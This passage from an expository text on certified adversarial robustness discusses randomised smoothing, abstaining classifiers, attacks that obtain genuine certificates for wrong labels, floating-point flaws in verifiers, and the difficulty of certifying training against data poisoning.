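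Progress on easy pictures raises the average radius most because $\Phi^{-1}$ is steep near 1. Raising $p_A$ from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76, and pictures with $p_A$ below one half add nothing to the average. Sun and colleagues exploited this deliberately. Partway through training they discarded the pictures that were hard for the network, then gave more weight to the easiest ones and searched for noise that still made the network misclassify them. At $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10 this gave an average radius of 0.760, slightly above the previous best of 0.757 and far above the 0.562 of ordinary noise training. But accuracy at radius zero was 59.3%, against 68.7% for ordinary noise training.

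The gain was real, since certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 23.7% to 38.9%, but the average does not show which inputs did worse as a result. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, or the whole distribution of $p_A$ if the number of samples may vary.

### Using more than the class probabilities

All three theorems on dimension concern guarantees that depend only on class probabilities at the input. A certificate can avoid these limits by using more information about the base classifier. Consider the earlier example of a classifier that returns "minus" between about $-0.67$ and $0.67$ and "plus" elsewhere. At zero with $\sigma = 1$, "plus" gets 50.4% of the votes, and the worst case consistent with this is a boundary only 0.01 away. Such a boundary would also give "plus" about 51% at $\sigma = 0.5$, but the actual classifier gives it about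 18%. Votes taken at $\sigma = 0.5$ therefore rule out the worst case that limited the certificate.

Yang and colleagues mention a "full-information" method that computes many statistics of the base classifier. It improves the certified radius but is about 100 times slower than methods that use only the votes. Whether using more than the votes can give useful $\ell_\infty$ radii on large images depends on the network, because some base classifiers behave like the worst case that vote-only methods assume.

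### Restricting the noise to feasible inputs

Much Gaussian noise is wasted on inputs that no camera could produce. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) smooths in a space with fewer dimensions, which removes directions that carry little information but that attackers can exploit. Changes in the discarded directions then have no effect on the prediction, so the certified region can be much larger than a ball. The classifier loses whatever information those directions held. The $\ell_\infty$ problem also remains if the retained directions include overall brightness, because brightening every pixel by $r$ is still a change of length $r\sqrt{d}$.

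Another idea is to discard noisy copies that fail some test and count votes only among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can produce false certificates. In its simplest example, the input is a number, the noise has $\sigma = 1$, and the filter keeps only copies below $-1$ (class 0) or above $1$ (class 1). At the input $-0.1$, 18.4% of all copies fall below $-1$ and 13.6% fall above $1$. Class 0 therefore gets 57.6% of the counted votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at zero, only 0.1 away. The certificate is false because the smoothing theorem applies to the probability that a noisy copy falls in a fixed set, whereas a class's share of the kept copies also depends on how many are kept, which changes as the input moves.

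Khilji and colleagues repair the certificate by counting discarded copies in the total. With $s_A$ and $s_B$ as the shares of all copies that survive and get each class, the radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(s_A) - \Phi^{-1}(s_B)\Big),$$

which gives exactly 0.1 in the example. They also prove that the ordinary formula is safe after all if the filter keeps a convex set, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The set of pictures with all values between 0 and 1 is convex, so restricting the noise to valid pixel values is sound. In practice one would draw each pixel's noise within its allowed range, because a whole CIFAR-10 picture with unrestricted noise at $\sigma = 0.5$ would almost never be valid.

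Filters based on a network's confidence usually aren't convex. Khilji and colleagues tested the released code of AuditVotes, a defence that keeps only confident predictions and uses the unsafe formula. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the code reported 60.07% certified accuracy. The corrected certificate gave 32.02% for the same filtered classifier, and ordinary unfiltered smoothing gave 39.17%. In a separate search of 128 selected pictures, the researchers confirmed 12 cases in which the prediction changed inside the reported radius. They also derived a better certificate for a specially designed non-convex filter by bounding the spread of the surviving noise. At radius 0.2, it certified 892 of 2,000 pictures, compared with 948 for unfiltered smoothing.

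### Letting the noise depend on the input

The smoothing proof assumes that $\sigma$ stays the same when the attacker changes the input. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that some existing methods with input-dependent noise may violate this assumption.

Even small variations in $\sigma$ matter in high dimensions. With $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, the noise typically has length 27.7, varying by only about 0.35 between draws. Raising $\sigma$ by 2% lengthens the noise by about 0.55, so a base classifier could often distinguish the two noise levels by length alone. A proof that holds for every base classifier must cover this case. This fits an earlier result, cited in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, that input-dependent noise also suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

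One sound solution is to keep $\sigma$ constant within each certified ball. Some methods do this by storing a ball and a noise level for each test image, but their predictions then depend on which images came before, and they can't process images in parallel. Sun and colleagues' dual smoothing, described in the previous section, avoids both problems by certifying the choice of $\sigma$ itself. Outside the certified ball, $\sigma$ can vary freely.

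Kumar and colleagues recommended input-dependent noise as a way forward. It can ease the trade-off between small and large $\ell_2$ radii, but it can't remove the factor of $1/\sqrt{d}$ for $\ell_\infty$ changes under the assumptions of Yang and colleagues, whose theorem already allows a different noise distribution for every input.

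## From certified inputs to claims about a model

A certificate covers one input, but anyone choosing a network wants to know whether the network is robust in general. Drawing that conclusion from certificates for test images requires further assumptions, any of which can fail: that new inputs resemble the test images, that the perturbation set contains the changes that matter, and that the computer carries out the arithmetic the proof assumes.

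### Certified accuracy as an estimate

Certified accuracy is a proportion in a sample. If a method certifies a share $p$ of $n$ randomly drawn test images, with the right label, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a certified accuracy of 60%, the standard error is about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 images, which gives a 95% range of about 59% to 61%. With 500 images, the standard error is about 2.2 points and the range is about 56% to 64%. Many smoothing experiments on ImageNet use only 500 images because each certificate takes so long to compute. If two networks are tested on different samples of that size, a two-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

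The calculation applies to new images from the same source as the test images. It gives no bound for photographs from another camera or country, and it treats the weights as fixed, so it doesn't cover changes to the training data. It also assumes that nobody used the test images to choose the network, although doing so is common in certified training.

A certified accuracy of 60% does not guarantee the prediction for any particular new picture, even one from the right source. Someone has to run the method on that picture, and the result then shows only that the prediction is constant, because the true label is unknown. In the ImageNet experiments of Zargarbashi and colleagues, ordinary smoothing certified 70.1% of unaltered pictures at a radius of 0.14, but only 56.1% were both certified and correctly classified, so one certificate in five was for a wrong label. With a larger network and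 a radius of 0.25, the figures were 79.0% and 55.2%, and three certificates in ten were for a wrong label.

### Individual, distributional and marginal guarantees

*Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. A distributional guarantee is a score computed in advance on a test set, and it holds on average for images from the same distribution. An individual guarantee comes from running the method on the input the model receives, which an attacker may already have changed.

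Suppose a defender receives a picture $x'$ and certifies that the model's prediction is the same throughout the norm ball of radius $r$ around it. If an attacker made $x'$ by changing some original picture $x$ by at most $r$ in that norm, then $x$ lies in the ball, so the defender knows without seeing $x$ that it gets the same prediction.

This argument fails for rotations. A program that rotates a picture has to fit the result back onto the pixel grid, usually by averaging neighbouring pixels, so rotating by 10 degrees and back again doesn't restore the original. A proof that $x'$ withstands all rotations of up to 10 degrees may therefore not cover the picture that was rotated to produce $x'$.

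Fischer and colleagues' distributional method measures this resampling error on training images and picks a bound about 1.5 times the largest error found. The network must also withstand $\ell_2$ changes of that size. They checked, with 99.9% confidence, that the bound holds for at least 99% of images, so it can be too small for an unusual one. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, certified accuracy was 97% on handwritten digits and 73% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where the median certified angle was the full 30 degrees. The ImageNet guarantee formally covers only random rotations, because finding the worst rotation for each large image took too long and the researchers used the worst of ten random ones instead.

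Their individual method starts from the received picture and uses interval arithmetic to compute a set containing every original that could have produced it. It then bounds the resampling error over this set. On handwritten digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10 degrees, the classifier was right 98% of the time, and for 76% of these the method certified that the original had the same label. This took about 46 seconds per image. The intervals lose too much precision for the method to work well on larger pictures.

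The fast test of Zargarbashi and colleagues, described in the section on smoothing, has what they call a marginal guarantee. If $F$ is the classifier and $B(x)$ the ball around a clean picture $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \mathbf{1}\{F(x') \neq F(x)\}\cdot \mathbb{P}(\text{the test approves } x')\Big] \leq \alpha.$$

The guarantee holds on average over clean pictures and over the sample used to set the test's threshold, even if an attacker chooses the worst change to each picture. A new clean picture must be exchangeable with that sample, which roughly means it could just as well have been one of the sample pictures. Training pictures can't serve as the sample because the network has already adapted to them. If the kind of picture changes after deployment, the guarantee doesn't hold again until someone sets a new threshold.

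The limit $\alpha$ also caps false approvals as a share of all pictures, so the share of approvals that are false can be higher. With $\alpha = 5\%$ and a test that approves only 20% of pictures, up to a quarter of the approvals could be false. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, Zargarbashi and colleagues found that no class had false approvals on more than 3.5% of its pictures, which is within the 5% tolerance, but about 12% of the approvals for cats and deer were false. The error rate was 10–11% for pictures whose confidence score was just above the threshold and 0.1% for the most confident tenth.

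### Inputs near a decision boundary

No useful classifier is robust at every input. If we gradually blend a picture that a network labels "cat" into one it labels "ship", the label changes somewhere along the way. At that point, arbitrarily small changes to the input alter the prediction, so the true radius is zero. The same argument applies to any classifier that gives more than one answer on a connected set of inputs.

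Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, get around this by letting the network abstain. They call a model $\epsilon$-globally robust if

$$\|x_1 - x_2\| \leq \epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x_1) = F(x_2) \;\text{ or the model abstains on } x_1 \text{ or } x_2$$

for every pair of inputs. Regions with different labels then have a strip at least $\epsilon$ wide between them in which the model gives no label.

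Their construction adds one more score to a network with known Lipschitz constants. If $j$ is the predicted class and $K_i$ bounds how fast the score $f_i$ can change, the abstain score is

$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{i \neq j}\big(f_i(x) + (K_i + K_j)\,\epsilon\big).$$

The network abstains unless $f_j$ is higher than the abstain score. Suppose "cat" scores 5.0, "dog" scores 4.2 and both constants are 2. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the abstain score is 4.6, so the network answers "cat". With $\epsilon = 0.25$, the abstain score is 5.2, so it abstains.

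Whenever the network gives an input a label, the prediction is constant within $\epsilon$ of that input. Inputs with different labels are therefore at least $2\epsilon$ apart, because if they were closer, their midpoint would lie within $\epsilon$ of both and would have to have both labels. Any sound deterministic verifier gives the same guarantee if the system withholds every prediction that the verifier can't certify. The advantage of a global Lipschitz constant is speed. Leino and colleagues certified the CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds, compared with more than ten hours for randomised smoothing.

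Global robustness is a property of the whole model, and it covers even inputs that look nothing like photographs. A network that always abstains is globally robust, so it also matters how often the model labels real data correctly. On CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, the underlying network labeled 77.0% of test images correctly. The version that can abstain labeled 58.4% correctly and withheld a correct answer on another 18.6%.

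An attacker can also cause abstentions, because a picture whose score only just exceeds the abstain score may lose its label after a tiny change. A picture is guaranteed to keep its label under every change of length $\epsilon$ only if the Lipschitz bound certifies it at $2\epsilon$. Abstentions may be acceptable for a filter that blocks uncertified inputs, but not for a car that needs to recognise a road sign.

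### Networks that ignore changes they should notice

Every certificate assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the ball. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested this assumption on handwritten digits, for which researchers had certified unusually large radii. One published network had a certified accuracy of 87% at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.4. At that radius, an attacker can darken a white pixel to 0.6 or brighten a black one to 0.4, which is enough to fade out one stroke and draw another.

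For each of 100 test digits, the researchers' program searched the dataset for the most similar digit of a different class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and changed the original to look as much like it as the radius permitted. One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. At radius 0.4, at least 70% of the people who saw a picture agreed on a new label for 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones.

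The certified network kept the original label on 96% of the automatic examples, as expected from its certificates. But its labels matched the people's on only 63% of those examples and on 12% of the handmade ones. The proofs were valid, but they guaranteed a wrong label on many of these pictures.

Adversarial training without certificates had the same effect. Among the automatically generated examples at radius 0.3 that had changed people's answers, an ordinary network agreed with people's new label 33% of the time, and a network trained to resist attacks of that size never did. In further tests, training against larger changes made networks agree with people less often.

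Choosing a better radius can't fully solve this. Shifting a whole image slightly can alter its pixel values a lot without changing what it shows, while some much smaller pixel changes do change what it shows. A radius large enough to cover the harmless changes may therefore also cover some meaningful ones. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always ranks changes correctly is as hard as solving the classification task, because such a distance would let one classify any picture by finding the nearest labelled one.

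Today's certified radii for photographs are probably too small for this problem to matter much. Tramèr and colleagues give two ImageNet examples in which an $\ell_2$ change of about 20 replaces the main object with a piece of fruit, whereas smoothing certifies radii of up to about 3. They also cite evidence that $\ell_\infty$ changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people on CIFAR-10, which is about three times the largest radius that certified training usually targets. The problem would grow if methods could certify much larger balls.

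### Wrong labels with genuine certificates

An attacker who can make larger changes than the certificate covers may be able to get a certificate for the altered picture. The Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) introduced in *Breaking certified defenses*, searches for a change that produces a wrong label with as large a certified radius as possible. It penalises roughness, shifts in average colour and differences between the red, green and blue channels, but does not limit the length of the change. The result often looks like soft shading across the picture.

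The attack on randomised smoothing averages the loss over 400 noisy copies of each image so that most copies get the same wrong label. The following table compares the average certified radii of natural images with those of the altered, mislabelled ones.

| Dataset | $\sigma$ | Natural pictures | Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
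| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered pictures get larger radii on average, but on ImageNet this is true only at the lowest noise level. They tried only ten target classes on ImageNet, so a longer search might have found larger radii. On CIFAR-10, a defender who took a large radius as a sign that a picture was unaltered would trust the altered pictures more.

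The attack also worked on networks trained with CROWN-IBP, a method that certifies $\ell_\infty$ balls. At a radius of 8/255, about 33% of attacked pictures received a wrong label with a valid certificate, while about 28% of natural pictures received a correct label with a valid certificate. For the larger networks at 2/255, these figures were 50% and 46%.

These certificates are all true. The prediction is constant in the ball around the altered picture, but the original lies outside that ball, so an attacker who has to stay within the certified radius can't use this attack. The attack does show that a picture can look unchanged to a person and still be far outside the ball.

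### Rounding errors

Most proofs assume exact real numbers, and an attacker can exploit the difference between these and computer arithmetic. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They darkened a picture until the verifier could only just prove it robust, and changing the brightness factor by another ten-millionth would have made the proof fail. They then used the verifier to find the picture in the ball with the smallest margin, which was barely above zero. Random changes to this picture of at most $2 \cdot 10^{-7}$ per value produced rounding errors large enough to change the label.

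Jia and Rinard found false certificates caused by rounding errors for networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Software libraries compute the same layer in several ways, each with its own rounding errors, so they had to search separately for each implementation. A network that is safe on one processor may therefore fail on another. They also prove that any continuous network that is robust somewhere and doesn't always give the same answer has pictures right at the limit of its robustness. Ordinary test pictures rarely come this close to the limit, so certified accuracy should hardly change, but an attacker can deliberately choose pictures that do.

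Randomised smoothing can fail by a much wider margin. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) constructed a base classifier whose input is a single number $x$. It subtracts $a = 210/255$ from $x$, adds it back, and returns 1 if the result is exactly $x$ and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic it would always return 1, but on a computer, rounding can change the last digits of the result, so it can return 0.

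The computer makes a noisy copy $x$ of $a$ by adding noise to $a$ and rounding the sum, and such numbers almost always pass the test. Noisy copies of 0 pass only 46% of the time. The smoothed classifier therefore returns class 1 at $a$ and class 0 at the input 0, which is about 0.8 from $a$. Yet with $\sigma = 0.5$ and 100,000 samples, the standard calculation certifies a radius of 1.26 around $a$, or 1.9 with the Clopper-Pearson bound that most programs use.

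The smoothing theorem requires the noisy copies of two nearby inputs to overlap heavily. In floating-point arithmetic, the last digits of a noisy value can show which input it came from. For most brightness levels, Voráček and Hein found another level at most 2/255 away that could not produce some of the first level's noisy values. If each noisy value has a 99% chance of being one the second level could also produce, the chance that this holds for all of 1,536 independent values, half the number in a CIFAR-10 picture, is about two in ten million.

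Voráček and Hein used this effect to build a two-class classifier with 100% certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, although every picture has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company that knew the test pictures could use such a classifier for them and an ordinary network for all other inputs. Voráček and Hein compare this to the car makers whose diesel engines detected emissions tests.

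All these methods can be made sound. Verifiers can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, as some already do, or work with quantised networks, which avoid floating-point numbers. In Lipschitz networks, rounding errors start at about $10^{-8}$ per layer, and the networks' small Lipschitz constants keep them from growing much. For smoothing, Voráček and Hein give a sound procedure for inputs whose values come from a fixed set, such as ordinary image files. It adds hardly any time and gave very similar certificates for the normal networks they tested. Published smoothing results are therefore probably close to correct, but a buyer who doesn't trust the seller should insist on the sound version.

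### Does certification make a system secure?

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. Their main point is that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, and the different prediction may be the right one. A certificate therefore can't show whether someone has attacked an input.

Cullen and colleagues add that attackers don't have to respect the chosen norm, and that certificates can help attackers. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), an earlier paper on which they rely, describes an attack that uses the certified radius to narrow its search. The paper reports that this attack found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change to the input by more than 10%. Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only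 to trusted users. They also worry that words like "guaranteed" lead people to neglect other protections, which would make certification "security theater".

The first argument is correct but limited, because a defender often needs to know only whether an alteration changed the answer, not whether someone altered the picture. If the attacker's change is no larger than the certified radius of the received picture, the answer is unchanged. Cullen and colleagues accept this for attackers whose changes have a known size limit. Against such attackers, certified accuracy is also a guaranteed minimum, which testing with attacks cannot provide. The main weakness of the guarantee is that few defenders have good reason to believe that an attacker will stay within half a unit of $\ell_2$ distance.

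The advice to keep certificates secret has limited value, because an attacker who has the weights can usually compute them. Adversarial examples found using the certificates still lie outside the certified radius, so they don't violate the guarantee.

Cullen and colleagues also suggest that a certification method currently provides reliable, actionable information only when it fails to certify an input. This seems wrong for loose methods such as interval arithmetic, which often fail to certify predictions that are robust.

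Cullen and colleagues' concern about complacency is plausible, but they present no study of how users respond to certificates. They discuss the objection that partial protection is better than none, and answer that overconfidence could cancel the benefit. Whether it does probably depends on how the seller describes the guarantee. A statement that names the norm, the radius, the test distribution and the software is much harder to misunderstand than the word "certified" alone. Even that statement would not cover backdoors, which they list among the attacks outside the scope of these certificates. An attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering with the training data, before there is a finished network to certify.

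## Why a certificate for a trained network does not cover its training

A point-wise certificate is a proof about a network with fixed weights. In a data poisoning attack, someone alters the training data, which changes the weights before the proof begins. However tight the proof is, it applies only to the network trained on the altered data. Ruling out such attacks requires a proof about every network that training could have produced.

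### How attackers poison data

Developers rarely check all the data they train on. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* that datasets for pre-training and fine-tuning are often too large to check rigorously. They cite an experiment in which poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to make a model misclassify chosen examples.

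A spam filter that learns from its users is especially vulnerable to false training labels, because an attacker can report legitimate emails as spam and mark spam as harmless. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* considers an attacker who chooses which labels to change separately for each test input. On a set of dog and fish pictures, this attacker could reduce an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%, far worse than guessing.

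Other attackers want to leave overall accuracy unchanged. In a backdoor attack, they add a trigger to some training examples so that the model makes a particular error whenever the trigger appears in an input. A lane-detection system with a backdoor might misread the road markings whenever a traffic cone is in view, and tests without traffic cones would not reveal the problem.

### Two claims with different quantifiers

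Let $A$ be the training algorithm, so that $A(D)$ is the set of weights it produces from the dataset $D$. An ordinary certificate for the input $x$ and a training-time certificate for the same input make these two claims:

$$\forall x' \in B(x, \epsilon): \quad \arg\max_j f_\theta(x')_j = y$$

$$\forall D' \in \mathcal{B}(D): \quad \arg\max_j f_{A(D')}(x)_j = y$$

In the first claim, the weights $\theta$ are fixed and the input varies, whereas in the second the input is fixed and the weights vary with the dataset. The perturbation set $\mathcal{B}(D)$ therefore contains datasets. It might allow an attacker to change up to $n$ labels, alter every training picture slightly, or replace up to $n$ examples with anything.

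The first claim can hold while the second fails. Take a classifier for single numbers that puts its threshold halfway between the averages of its two classes. The training data are 0, 1 and 2 with label A, and 8, 9 and 10 with label B. The averages are 1 and 9, so the threshold is 5 and the input 4.5 gets label A. Changing the input by less than 0.5 does not change its label, so a certificate with a radius of 0.4 is correct.

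Now an attacker relabels the 0 as B. The averages become 1.5 and 6.75, the threshold falls to 4.125, and 4.5 gets label B. The poisoned classifier can even have a valid certificate for this answer, since 4.5 is 0.375 from the new threshold.

The second claim can also hold while the first fails. If the attacker can shift each training number by at most 0.001, the threshold moves by at most 0.001. The input 4.99 therefore keeps its label for every dataset the attacker can produce, but raising the input by 0.02 changes the label.

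In a backdoor attack, the attacker both alters the training data and later adds a trigger to the input. *FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) therefore also defines a combined claim that the prediction is $y$ for every $D'$ in $\mathcal{B}(D)$ and every $x'$ in the ball around $x$.

A developer can use the second claim without a clean copy of a possibly poisoned dataset. If an attacker changed at most $n$ labels, the clean dataset differs from the received one in at most $n$ labels and so lies in the perturbation set around it. A certificate computed from the received data then guarantees that training on the clean data would have given $x$ the same label.

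Ordinary certificates can also become invalid without any attacker. If the developer of the number classifier adds a legitimate new example, 6 with label B, the threshold moves to 4.625. The input 4.5 keeps its label, but its old certificate with a radius of 0.4 is false, because 4.7 gets label B. Fine-tuning a network likewise changes its weights, so someone has to certify each input again.

### Training as one long function

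Training is a function that takes a dataset and returns weights. It consists of much the same operations as a deep network, so the methods for bounding deep networks might work on it too. In *FullCert*, Lorenz and colleagues treat training a network and then classifying an input as one long computation, and they propagate sets of values through it step by step.

In principle, a certificate can cover training too. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) write a whole training run as a single optimisation problem whose solution is the exact worst case under data poisoning. But they tested this only on models with one linear layer. With 100 training points and a one-hour limit, they could prove the exact worst case for no more than five changed labels.

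Other methods enclose the reachable parameter set, which contains every set of weights that training could produce from a dataset in the perturbation set. The enclosure is usually a box with one interval per weight. If every choice of weights in the box gives $x$ the label $y$, then $x$ has a training-time certificate. Several features of training make this box much harder to keep small than the boxes used to certify a finished network.

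An attacker can change many training examples at once. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 pictures, with about 154 million values in total. Often the attacker can alter only a few examples but can choose which ones. There are about $10^{170}$ ways to choose 50 pictures out of 50,000, and a sound bound has to cover them all.

Boxes cover all these choices because their bounds use the worst choice for each weight separately. Suppose the attacker may alter only one example, and altering the first would change only the first weight, while altering the second would change only the second. The box then includes changes to both weights at once, which no permitted attack can cause. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that, because of such impossible combinations, their method often needs larger batches or fewer passes over the data than usual to give useful guarantees.

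A simple formula gives the exact certificate for a linear classifier whose weights are known. But Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved that finding how robust a prediction is to changed training labels is NP-complete even for linear classifiers.

Training is also harder to certify because the weights become unknowns. In a finished network, an affine layer multiplies uncertain inputs by known weights. If an input lies between 2.9 and 3.1 and its weight is exactly 2, the product lies between 5.8 and 6.2. If the weight is only known to lie between 1.9 and 2.1, the product lies between 5.51 and 6.51, a range two and a half times as wide. Linear programs can no longer describe such a layer exactly, because they can multiply a variable only by a constant.

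The backward pass, which computes the gradients, multiplies uncertain gradients by the same uncertain weights. It also uses the derivative of each ReLU, which is 0 when the neuron is off and 1 when it is on. If a neuron's input lies between $-0.001$ and $0.001$, its output varies by at most 0.001, but its derivative can be either 0 or 1. Even such narrow bounds on the input therefore don't determine whether the training example changes that neuron's weights.

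Loose bounds from the forward pass make this worse. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) describes a small network whose output on one training example can never exceed 0, although interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2. The gradient of the loss with respect to the output is $-1$ if the output is at most 1, and 0 if it is higher. The true gradient is therefore always $-1$, but the interval method has to allow everything from $-1$ to 0.

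Finally, training a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 100 passes over the training set, in batches of 128 pictures, takes about 39,000 updates. Each update has a forward and a backward pass through the network, so the whole computation is more than half a million layers deep, and errors in the bounds carry over from each update to the next. Certified training can tighten the bounds of a finished network by adjusting its weights, but a proof about training has to cover those adjustments too.

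### One weight and an uncertain label

Even a model with a single weight shows how fast these errors can grow. Let the model multiply its input by a weight $\theta$, and train it on one example with input 1 and label $y$. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$, the gradient is $\theta - y$. Training starts at $\theta_0 = 0$ and uses steps of size 0.1:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - 0.1\,(\theta_t - y).$$

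The original label is 1, and an attacker may have shifted it by up to 0.01 before training. For any given label, each update removes a tenth of the remaining distance between $\theta$ and $y$, so

$$\theta_t = (1 - 0.9^t)\,y.$$

The exact uncertainty in $\theta_t$ is therefore $0.01\,(1 - 0.9^t)$, which tends to 0.01 and never exceeds it.

Interval arithmetic adds the radii of two intervals when it subtracts one from the other. If $\theta_t$ has radius $r_t$, the gradient has radius $r_t + 0.01$, and the next weight has radius

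$$r_{t+1} = r_t + 0.1\,(r_t + 0.01) = 1.1\,r_t + 0.001.$$

Starting from $r_0 = 0$, this gives $r_t = 0.01\,(1.1^t - 1)$.

| Updates | $\theta$ for the original label | Exact radius | Interval radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.0065 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 0.93 | 0.0093 | 0.098 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 0.0099 | 1.16 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.0100 | 138 |

The interval radius grows exponentially because $\theta_t$ appears twice in the update and interval arithmetic treats the two appearances as if they could take different values. A higher $\theta_t$ has a larger gradient, so the update subtracts more from it, and the differences between possible weights actually shrink by a tenth with each update. Interval arithmetic combines the highest possible weight with the gradient of the lowest, so the radius it computes grows by a tenth instead.

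Suppose the model answers "yes" whenever $\theta$ is positive. The answer is then "yes" after every update, whichever label the attacker chose. Interval arithmetic can prove this only up to update 48, because its lower bound on $\theta$ is negative from update 49 onwards.

### When the intervals diverge

In *FullCert*, Lorenz and colleagues analysed when this kind of failure begins. They considered gradient descent on a loss with a single minimum $\theta^*$ and followed a standard convergence proof, which tracks the squared distance $h_t = (\theta_t - \theta^*)^2$. An update with step size $\lambda_t$ changes it by

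$$h_{t+1} - h_t = -2\lambda_t(\theta_t - \theta^*)\nabla J(\theta_t) + \lambda_t^2\big(\nabla J(\theta_t)\big)^2.$$

Training converges if the first term is negative and the second is small enough. For single numbers, the first term is always negative away from the minimum, because $\theta_t - \theta^*$ and the gradient are both positive when $\theta_t$ is too high and both negative when it is too low. With intervals, multiplication guarantees a negative term only while the interval of possible weights doesn't overlap the interval of possible minima. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that the intervals start to diverge once this guarantee is lost.

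The one-weight example behaves as they predict. The minimum is $y$, which lies between 0.99 and 1.01, and the upper end of the interval for $\theta$ first passes 0.99 at update 23. Up to then, each update raises the lower end, which reaches 0.83 and then falls with every later update.

The failure here comes from the method that computes the bounds, since gradient descent converges for every permitted label. Lorenz and colleagues show that a hypothetical certifier without over-approximation would converge whenever gradient descent converges on every dataset in the perturbation set.

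Lorenz and colleagues recommend fewer updates and smaller steps. Fewer updates clearly suit the example, where stopping at update 23 gives the best lower bound. Smaller steps are more doubtful, because training then needs more of them. For the original label, $\theta$ comes within 1% of its final value after 7 updates with steps of 0.5, 44 with steps of 0.1, and 459 with steps of 0.01. The interval radii at those points are 0.16, 0.65 and 0.95, so smaller steps give looser bounds here for the same quality of fit.

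### Why rearranging does not save deep networks

For one weight, there is an easy cure. Collecting the two appearances of $\theta_t$ gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = 0.9\,\theta_t + 0.1\,y.$$

Each unknown now appears once, so the interval radius becomes $0.9\,r_t + 0.001$, which is exact and tends to 0.01.

This fix can fail with only three weights. An example is a linear model with three strongly correlated inputs, where each input has an average square of 1 over the training data and an average product of 0.9 with each of the others. With a step size of 0.1, the rearranged update multiplies each weight by 0.9, subtracts 0.09 times each of the other two and adds a term that depends on the labels. For given labels, this brings any two possible sets of weights closer together. But when the weights are bounded by a box, the interval widths are multiplied by the absolute values of these factors and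 added. Since $0.9 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 1.08$, the total width grows by at least 8% per update. This is the wrapping effect described in the section on interval bounds.

In a deep network, the numbers that multiply the weights are unknown too. If the input is 1 and the model multiplies it by two weights in turn, $w_1$ and then $w_2$, the rearranged update for the first weight with step size $\lambda$ is

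$$w_1' = w_1\,(1 - \lambda w_2^2) + \lambda w_2\,y.$$

Here $w_1$ appears once but $w_2$ appears twice, and the update for $w_2$ likewise contains $w_1$ twice. After one update, both weights depend on the same label and on each other's old values, and a box does not capture these dependencies. In a network with ReLUs, the formula also changes whenever a neuron switches on or off, so no single rearrangement works for every dataset.

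One could instead keep a formula for how each weight depends on the uncertain data. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) does this for linear regression. Exact formulas grow exponentially with the number of updates, so the researchers simplified them after each update. With an ordinary simplification the bounds could still diverge, but the researchers found one that guarantees stable bounds for ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights. *MIBP-Cert* keeps the two appearances of each weight linked by computing every update exactly, which requires solving two hard optimisation problems per weight and update.

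### Adding noise to the training data

Randomised smoothing needs no bounds on individual operations, but the usual noise on the test input protects only against changes to that input. It does not protect against poisoning, which changes the base classifier.

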